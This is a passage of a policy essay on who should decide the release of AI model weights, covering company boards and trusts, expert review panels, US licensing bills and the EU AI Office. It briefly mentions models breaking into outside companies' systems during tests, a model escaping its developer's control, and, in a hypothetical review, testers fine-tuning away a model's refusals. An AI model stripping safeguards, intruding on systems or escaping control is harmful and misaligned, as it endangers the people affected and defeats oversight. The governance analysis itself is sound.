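Companies have delayed or withheld models on safety grounds, but little public evidence suggests that an internal body forced them to. Altman announced the gpt-oss delays himself. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, as Zhang notes, but nobody has reported that the trust or the board had to insist. Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever used its power. It may never have done so, or it may have won changes in private because management knew it could use that power.

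Google offers two clearer examples, both involving hosted chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused to let researchers release an early chatbot, later called LaMDA, because it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards. Google moved faster after OpenAI's ChatGPT succeeded. In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended against launching Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that their director changed their document to play down the risks, but she said she had corrected mistaken assumptions. Google launched Bard that month and called it an experiment.

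No internal body is publicly known to have stopped a company's leaders from publishing weights they wanted to publish. Such bodies are new and work confidentially, so this is weak evidence that they never will. But their supporters can cite little beyond the bodies' written powers.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal power as an internal body can have. It controlled the company, had no duty to maximise investors' profits and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November four of its six members did so, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

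Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out because employees threatened to resign and the company was worth little without them. The same threat could defeat a committee or a trust. In 2024 Amodei told TIME the crisis had persuaded him that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", since its checks and balances made a repeat much harder. Those checks may make a sudden dismissal less likely, but they do not stop employees from resigning.

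Still, the episode is only indirect evidence about release decisions, because the board was not trying to stop a particular model. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The directors also gave employees very little explanation. A committee that held back one model for two months and published its reasons would be asking much less of the staff, and might well keep their support.

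The crisis also showed that a board can lack accurate information about releases. Helen Toner, a director who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) recounts that former directors testified that Altman had misled them, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought and lost in May 2026. A veto is of little use to directors who don't know that a release is coming or wrongly believe that the safety staff have cleared it. Outside evaluators embedded in a company could give its directors a second source of information.

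### Who can change Anthropic's trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also describes a new single share, held by a company belonging to the co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Employees other than the founders get a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters.

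In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. According to the filing, however, people who buy shares on the stock market "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. The earlier worry that investors would override the trust for profit has therefore become less pressing.

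Anthropic's trust can restrain a chief executive who lacks the support of the other founders or the staff. If they all wanted to publish a dangerous model, the trust could probably only delay them, because its directors could refuse until the founders and employees overruled it. The founders and employees would have a formal right to do so, which OpenAI's chief executive and staff lacked when they prevailed over the board in 2023.

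This could change as founders leave. Their special share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists the two members of the board's safety and risk committee as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The trustees and committee members would all depend heavily on Anthropic's staff in judging whether a model's weights were safe to publish.

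## Independent expert panels

A panel of experts outside both the company and the government would have no financial stake in a model and no state power to punish its developer. It could also apply the same criterion to every developer that joined. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) notes that within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A shared panel could have required the same tests of all three companies if they had all agreed to join.

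### The 2022 proposal for a review board

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a review board for foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. They thought developers should not set their release policies alone, because one unsafe release could harm everyone and developers were separately rediscovering the same problems.

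By "release" they meant giving outside researchers access to a model, its code or its data. Launches to the general public were out of scope. The board would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it most wants.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goals, the kind of access and computing power needed, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
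3. The board's chairs assign at least three reviewers, one of them from the developer. The reviewers judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and its ethics plan, and can question the researcher.
4. The chairs recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal.
5. The developer decides. It can depart from the recommendation, but the wider community would know that it had.

The scheme was voluntary, and the developer was both a reviewer and the final judge. Liang and colleagues relied on publicity and on the chance that reviewers would raise something the developer had missed. They expected norms to emerge from many small decisions, each about a particular researcher and purpose. This approach makes sense for research access but works less well for publishing weights, which go to everybody for every purpose. A board deciding on weight release has no applicant to assess,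 so it has to judge the model.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers assess how people might alter a model before they release it, that developers and open-source communities write common release standards together, and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. It also calls for a body with members from several sectors to manage research access, because a developer that receives too many requests may favour researchers who serve its commercial interests.

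One proposal for larger decisions is that laboratories set up democratically selected oversight boards. Members of the public, drawn by lot, could sit on the board or elect its members from a list of nominees. Two or three board members might have to follow the result of a public poll or the decision of a citizens' assembly when they vote. Drawing lots would stop a developer from choosing who oversees it. But people drawn by lot would depend heavily on staff to explain the test results, so letting them elect qualified nominees seems better than seating them on the board.

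### Who would apply the tiers

A panel that can only approve or reject a release will sometimes have to choose between withholding a useful model and allowing the release of a dangerous one. Tiered schemes add options between these two, but they differ in who assigns a model to a tier.

Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers would need approval to download it, much as they do for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a closed environment without getting the weights. Developers would run the access programmes, using the safety institutes' thresholds, but no single body would settle a disputed case.

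Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones, with the developer choosing the zone. A green model can be released in full, a yellow one gets a staged or restricted release, and a red one's release is suspended until the developer has re-evaluated it. Tse and colleagues recommend an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed ones, but this would rarely apply because open models usually trail closed ones by some months.

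Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take the release decision away from developers. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people will use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates, and nobody may publish the weights of a top-tier system. They consider self-assignment by developers fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse, so they prefer to have an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign the tiers. Internationally, a standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols.

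National safety institutes, however, are mostly government bodies, so they are independent of developers but not of the state. The comparison with the IETF is also too optimistic. The IETF cannot force anyone to adopt a protocol, and companies follow its standards largely because equipment that doesn't meet them won't work with everyone else's. A developer that ignored an access tier would not face this compatibility problem.

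Restricted downloads can also fail. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Seger and colleagues suggest putting a unique fingerprint on each copy where possible. A fingerprint might identify who leaked a copy, but it wouldn't undo the leak.

### How a biosecurity panel changed its mind

In 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises it on research that people could misuse, whether journals should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Like the release of model weights, publication could not be undone. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers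 use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

NSABB's 22 voting members and about two dozen others spent five and a half weeks on the question, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, and the journals agreed to consider it only if health officials and flu researchers who needed the missing details could still get them. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) reports that by March 2012 the government had found no secure way to arrange this.

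That month the board met again to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's. On Fouchier's it voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons:

| | The 12 in the majority | The 6 in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No; the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne | Yes; the altered virus spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the natural strain |
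| Would it help public health? | It might help officials watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines | Perhaps, but not soon, because surveillance was too weak to use the data |
| What about other countries? | Withholding the data could damage cooperation on flu | Cooperation mattered, but did not justify publishing this paper |

Members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the same papers but disagreed about whether the data were dangerous. The board later acknowledged that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

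One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, blamed the way officials had run the meeting. CIDRAP News, published by the research centre he directs, reported on his leaked letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He wrote that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and nobody who tracked H5N1 outbreaks on the ground spoke. He also called the classified security briefing useless. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that NIH denied designing the agenda to produce a particular outcome and said the board's task had been to judge the revised papers. Even if NIH was right, it had both funded the research and organised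 the meeting at which the board judged it.

The American government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Fouchier also needed a Dutch export licence. He first said he would submit the paper without applying for one, as reported in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He had a licence by 27 April. His revision explained the purpose of the research better and added material on how the virus spread and how harmful it was. The methods and results stayed the same, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1*. By late June, seven months after the board's first advice, both papers had been published in full.

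The board could change its mind in March because it had first advised withholding details. Its compromise failed because nobody had built a way to share those details with a limited group. A panel that wanted to put a model in a middle tier would have the same problem unless a secure access programme already existed. It would also need the developer's cooperation, since a developer can post weights on its own website without a journal's approval.

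### What Meta gave its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing appeals in 2020, can make binding decisions, which NSABB could not. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta also cannot punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by stopping members' salaries, because an irrevocable trust pays them. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. But Meta has been the main source of the money, so when the trust runs low, the board will depend on Meta's willingness to provide more.

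The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set the suspension at two years. The board had asked the company 46 questions, of which it refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The board's binding ruling therefore changed Facebook's decision, but the company still controlled some of the evidence.

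The board's authority is also narrow. Meta has to answer the board's recommendations about its general policies but need not follow them. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily, but it had no power to block them. A developer could similarly get around a release panel if it were able to redefine which models the panel reviews.

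### Choices in designing a panel for weights

NSABB saw the bird flu papers after the experiments were over, and concluded that researchers and officials should deal with such risks much earlier. Early review matters for model weights too, because a developer has to decide before training whether to leave hazardous material out of the data. Review should therefore be triggered both by a notice before training and by a full submission before release. It should also cover updates. Fouchier told the March meeting that he had found another mutation that was not in his paper, and Osterholm expected the same argument over the next manuscript. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or release method, and a panel could adopt the same rule.

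Liang and colleagues warned against letting developers dominate a board, but also against excluding them, since the board might then lose touch with practice. Osterholm's complaint is one reason to let people from the industry testify but not vote. It may be hard to find enough neutral experts, because many people who understand the most capable models own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Banning such ties would make the panel more independent but somewhat less expert.

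All participating developers should fund the panel, in amounts fixed years ahead, so that no decision affects its income. Seger and colleagues warn that a developer that hires its own reviewers may choose "friendly" ones. They also describe "independence by permissions," in which researchers can reach their own conclusions but the developer decides what they may study. The panel's founding agreement should therefore give it the right to examine test results and weights, although good access doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find a fault.

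A panel also needs a standard of proof. NSABB favoured publication unless people could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm in the near term, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. In November 2012 it listed four attributes to weigh in deciding whether to restrict a flu paper: the altered virus could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, vaccines and other countermeasures were inadequate, and misuse would take little further information or unusual skill. Similar criteria could work for weights. The voting rule also matters. Twelve of the 18 votes favoured publishing Fouchier's paper, so a three-quarters requirement would have blocked it.

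The panel's deadline has to be short. The bird flu process took seven months, which is longer than the average gap between the best hosted and open models, so a panel that slow might finish after a competitor had already published an equivalent model.

Making a panel's decisions binding is harder, because a private panel has no legal power of its own. Even the EU's official scientific panel can only alert regulators to a dangerous model. A developer could promise by contract not to publish a model without the panel's clearance, and websites such as Hugging Face could promise not to host a model the panel had refused. A court could enforce the developer's promise while the developer still had the only copy, but once others had copies, the court could do little more than award damages. Rival companies that agree to hold back products also risk an antitrust case, so the panel might need the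 kind of safe harbour that American laboratories have already requested. A contract would not affect developers that declined to sign it.

Published reasons let outsiders check a panel's work. NSABB printed the minority's arguments beside the majority's, so readers can still judge the dispute. A panel on weight releases could do the same but would have to leave out details that explain how to misuse the model. Appeals should go to different people, who hear witnesses from both sides. The developer should not release the weights until the time for appeals has passed.

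### A model goes through review

The table sets out rules for an imaginary panel that reviews models before publication.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Notice before any large training run; full review if the finished model or an update matches the best open models in biology or hacking |
| Membership | Nine specialists without financial ties to developers, elected for a single six-year term by citizens drawn by lot |
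| Funding | A levy on all participating developers, fixed for five years and held in trust |
| Access | The weights on a secure server, permission to fine-tune them, and all test results |
| Standard of proof | The developer must complete the required tests; five members must then find that release would make a specific serious harm much easier |
| Deadline | 45 days from a complete submission, after which the developer wins clearance automatically |
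| Binding force | A contract with developers and hosting websites; the panel can clear a model, limit it to vetted users or refuse it, and any restriction lasts six months |
| Reasons | Published within ten days, without dangerous details |
| Appeal | Within 14 days, to five reserve members, who have 30 days to decide; no publication while an appeal is possible or pending |

Fennimore, a hypothetical developer, tells the panel on 1 March 2027 that it is about to train a large model. The panel's staff suggest leaving detailed virology papers out of the training data, and Fennimore agrees. It submits the finished model and its test results on 21 June, which gives the panel until 5 August.

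The panel's testers fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. It is no better at biology than models already available, but it breaks into practice copies of hospital networks that no open model has breached. At a hearing on 22 July, Fennimore points out that two hosted models can do the same. A hospital security team says it needs the weights to find its own weaknesses. On 4 August the panel votes six to three against general publication, because the operators of the hosted models can cut off an attacker and Fennimore could not once the weights were public. The panel allows Fennimore to give fingerprinted copies to 40 vetted security teams, and publishes its reasons and the dissent on 12 August.

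Fennimore appeals on 17 August. If nothing else changed, the restriction could last until 4 February 2028. But on 26 August a developer that never joined the panel publishes a model with the same hacking skills. The reserve members hear from Fennimore and the hospital team, and on 15 September they vote four to one to allow publication because the release would now add little risk. Fennimore publishes the weights the next day, 87 days after submitting them. The security teams had about three weeks to prepare before attackers could download an equivalent model. Fennimore has lost its lead to a competitor outside the panel and may not renew its contract.

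## Government licences for release: the US proposals

A government can bind every developer in its territory, including those that have not signed a contract with a review panel. It can also demand documents, punish false statements, and fine or imprison people who publish model weights without permission. Members of Congress proposed several laws of this kind in 2026, but none had passed by early December. Some would require a licence before release, while others would let developers publish unless officials intervened.

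### The argument for a public licence

Most of the people a dangerous release could hurt have no dealings with the developer. Nobody can opt out of the risk from an engineered virus the way a patient can decline a new medicine. Since liability cannot cover the largest harms, supporters of licensing want someone who answers to the public to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Their second argument is that voluntary reviewers depend on what a developer chooses to show them. Meta, for example, was able to refuse to answer seven of its Oversight Board's questions about the Trump suspension. Under a licensing system, a company would face penalties for refusing a regulator's lawful demand for information, and would break the law if it released model weights after being denied a licence.

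Supporters also point out that other dangerous products already need permission. In American medicine, Congress first gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only a veto over new drugs. After a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, a new law made manufacturers send the FDA safety evidence before selling a drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, sales could begin. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and in 1962 Congress replaced the veto with a licence by barring the sale of any new drug until the FDA had approved it.

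The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must likewise certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA grounded the rest. Nobody could withdraw a model from use in this way once its weights had spread, so regulators would have to catch mistakes before licensing a release.

That makes permission in advance more valuable for weights, but also harder to give. A drug is a fixed substance that the FDA approves for stated uses, but anyone can fine-tune a published model for any purpose. A regulator would in effect be approving every version that people could cheaply make from it.

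### From a research proposal to SB 1047

Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out an early and influential version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They saw three difficulties with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after launch, and abilities spread quickly once someone publishes, copies or steals a model. They proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing. Licensing was the strictest enforcement option they considered. They noted that aviation, drug manufacturing and banking already used it, but warned that it could slow innovation.

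OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to test models before launch, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could audit them. The framework set no criteria for refusing a licence.

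Under the two senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the government would gather evidence first. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy covered systems unless they complied with it, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The bill, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would also require the department to use the results in a plan for Congress that recommends certification procedures and licensing requirements. Because developers need only take part in the programme to deploy a system, one that cooperated fully could apparently publish a model that had done badly in the tests.

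California came closest to passing a law that could have stopped a release. In August 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

1. Write and follow a safety plan, and publish a version of it.
2. Test before release whether the model could cause or help cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million.
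3. Hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

Under the final version of SB 1047, developers judged their own models and the state's attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules, so the bill did not create a licence. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a forum analysis of the bill as proposed, describes it as reasonable overall but says much depends on enforcement, which could make it too strict or too lax.

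The important rule for open weights kept the original developer responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned, unless that person had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Removing a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that, so a developer could not have relied on training its model to refuse harmful requests. Open release would have stayed legal, but only for a model that was acceptably safe without its safeguards. Early versions of the bill also seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy, which no publisher of weights can do. Amendments limited this duty to copies the developer controlled.

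The bill would have affected few open models at first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest, with about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, well under the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but gives the state no power to block a release.

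### Licensing and blocking bills in 2026

Interest in Congress grew after several models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In July 2026, after one such incident involving OpenAI, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Like any order issued after release, a shutdown or restriction would do little about weights that were already public.

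The Senate negotiations concern release more directly, because the bill under discussion would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar are drafting the bill, which would also give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and had not agreed how much power the government would get or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the bill as a long way from a deal.

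The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would apply long before release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that laboratories would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced", could change the definition as the technology improved, and would have complete access to the laboratories' data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison, and employees could be banned from the industry for ten. Such penalties could deter people at a company too small to pay for the harm it causes, which fines cannot do. But the secretary would have very wide discretion, both setting the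 threshold and deciding who could work above it.

Anthropic favours a much narrower power. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine laboratories and their models, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

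Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* pointed out that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but after the criticism the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

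Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

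Two of the most ambitious proposals appeared in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan had recently revised. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act is described as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

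| Proposal | Who would decide | Grounds for stopping a model | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The federal government | Officials judge it unsafe | Officials could block publication, and the developer could appeal to a federal court |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer lacks approval | No publication of an advanced model without approval |
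| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | In its sponsors' words, "serious and immediate danger" | The regulator would have to act before publication |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The secretary of a new Department of AI | The developer lacks a permit for "advanced" AI | Without a permit, a developer could not lawfully make the model it wanted to publish |
| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the death, injury or damage threshold | Publication could go ahead unless the department found such a risk in time |
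| Amodei's November plan | The government | Training is too risky | Officials could act before there were any weights to publish |

Appeals would favour developers under most of these schemes. The Senate draft expressly lets a company challenge a decision to block a release in federal court, and general administrative law allows challenges to most final federal agency decisions unless Congress provides otherwise. A person who feared an approved release would find it harder to sue, because American courts require a concrete injury and often don't count a small chance of a future disaster as one.

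### Immediate danger and open weights

A power to act against immediate danger suits hosted models better than open weights, because officials would have to block the publication of weights when nobody may yet have planned an attack.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that could guide a competent biologist through making a dangerous virus. The developer's lawyers would say this foreseeable risk is not imminent, since an attacker would still need months of laboratory work. If a court agreed, the government could do nothing until an attack was near, and by then it could not withdraw the weights. Periodic evaluations leave a similar gap, because a developer might publish a model between them. Congress could solve both problems by requiring an evaluation before a developer publishes any weights, and by letting the regulator block a release that would create a serious and irreversible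 risk, however long the harm might take to occur.

### Would the SAFE AI Act end open releases?

Critics of the SAFE AI Act say it would require federal permission to publish a model and would end open releases. The first criticism fits the MONITOR Act better. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Under an emergency power, a developer may publish unless the regulator intervenes. The sponsors also promise due process, and Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text.

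Still, the critics' worry has some basis. Maloy said that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that an outsider should check the work. If the final law made developers wait for that check before publishing, a slow evaluator could delay a release just as a slow licensing office could. The announcement does not mention open weights, so it gives their supporters no specific reassurance.

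The second criticism is too broad, because the act is meant for frontier models, and most open models are far less capable. How many it would cover depends on whether it defines "frontier" by a fixed level of ability or by comparison with the best current models. Since open models trail the best hosted ones by only a few months, a fixed level set at today's frontier would cover the leading open models within a year, while a relative definition might never cover them, even after they became dangerous.

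Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared in June that new rules could inadvertently ban open models. For example, a law that required developers to monitor users, or to be able to switch a model off, would be easy for the operator of a hosted model to obey but impossible for someone who publishes weights.

### Whether a regulator could do the work

A licensing office would need tests that tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". It concluded that some of the duties the blueprint lists have to come before others. The order matters for licensing too, because if Congress required proof of safety before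 adequate tests existed, the regulator might approve models on weak evidence.

The regulator could start with narrower questions that testers can already study, such as whether a fine-tuned model can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network. It could refuse licences to models that clearly fail these tests, and add more tests as the science improves. This would miss some dangers, but officials would not have to pretend they could certify a model as safe.

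Staffing also affects how long a licence takes. If each review took five people eight weeks, an office with 30 reviewers could run six reviews at once and complete about 39 a year. If ten developers each submitted one new model and five major updates a year, the office would receive 60 submissions and fall 21 behind. A model submitted at the end of the first year would then wait about six months for its review to begin, and a licensing law would bar its release during that time.

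Congress could let the office charge developers for reviews, as it has let the FDA charge drug companies since 1992. Even with these fees, the FDA aims to complete a standard drug review in about ten months, more than twice the usual gap between hosted and open models. Officials also have a reason to be slow, because the public will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster but will rarely hear about a useful model they delayed.

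Anthropic's draft would save public money by relying on private evaluators. Laboratories could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. In aviation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and congressional investigators later found that the company had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. A regulator can use private testers more safely if it assigns them to developers itself, collects the fees and repeats some of their tests.

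### Small developers and state laws

If a review cost $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model and 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. Lawmakers usually address this disparity with thresholds. SB 1047 based its threshold on training cost, while SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, which Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte, also focuses on frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

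These exemptions protect most small developers but can let dangerous models escape review. Newer small models keep catching up with older large ones, as NTIA noted in 2024, and a small company can fine-tune somebody else's model to make it much better at hacking. A better rule might exempt small developers by default and require a review only if a short, free government test finds a listed dangerous ability. A small team with a harmless model would then lose a few days and very little money.

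Open-source projects also divide work in ways that lawmakers may not anticipate when they write a licensing law. One group may publish a model, a second may compress it to run on a laptop, and a volunteer may combine it with another model and post the result. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that many proposals assume one company develops a product and controls its distribution. In recent California debates, open-source developers spotted such mismatches and persuaded lawmakers to change the bills. Slater warns that this took technical and legal expertise, which many projects lack. A federal law should therefore state who needs the licence. If the law required a licence for every altered copy, volunteers would have to stop or ignore the law. If only the original publisher needed one, the review would have to cover what others could easily do with the weights, as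 SB 1047 did.

State laws could add a second authority over releases. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California announced proposals in November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. Although the operator of a hosted model can try to block users in one state, a developer cannot keep published weights out of a single state. If California could lawfully forbid a release, its decision would therefore apply in practice to the whole country.

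## What the EU AI Office can do about open-weight models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves the decision to release model weights with the developer, who doesn't need permission to publish them. The developer of a very capable model must assess its risks, reduce them and report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the office is dissatisfied, it can demand information and test the model. The Commission can then tell the developer to take the model off the market, and fine it for refusing.

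This arrangement has advantages over a licence. Releases do not need approval, so a slow regulator does not delay harmless ones. A single body also enforces the rules in all 27 member states. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's privacy law, which national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. Few large developers want to lose a market of about 450 million people. The main drawback for open weights is that the Office's strongest powers are designed to correct mistakes after release.

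### Which models the strict rules cover

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25, exceeds the EU threshold.

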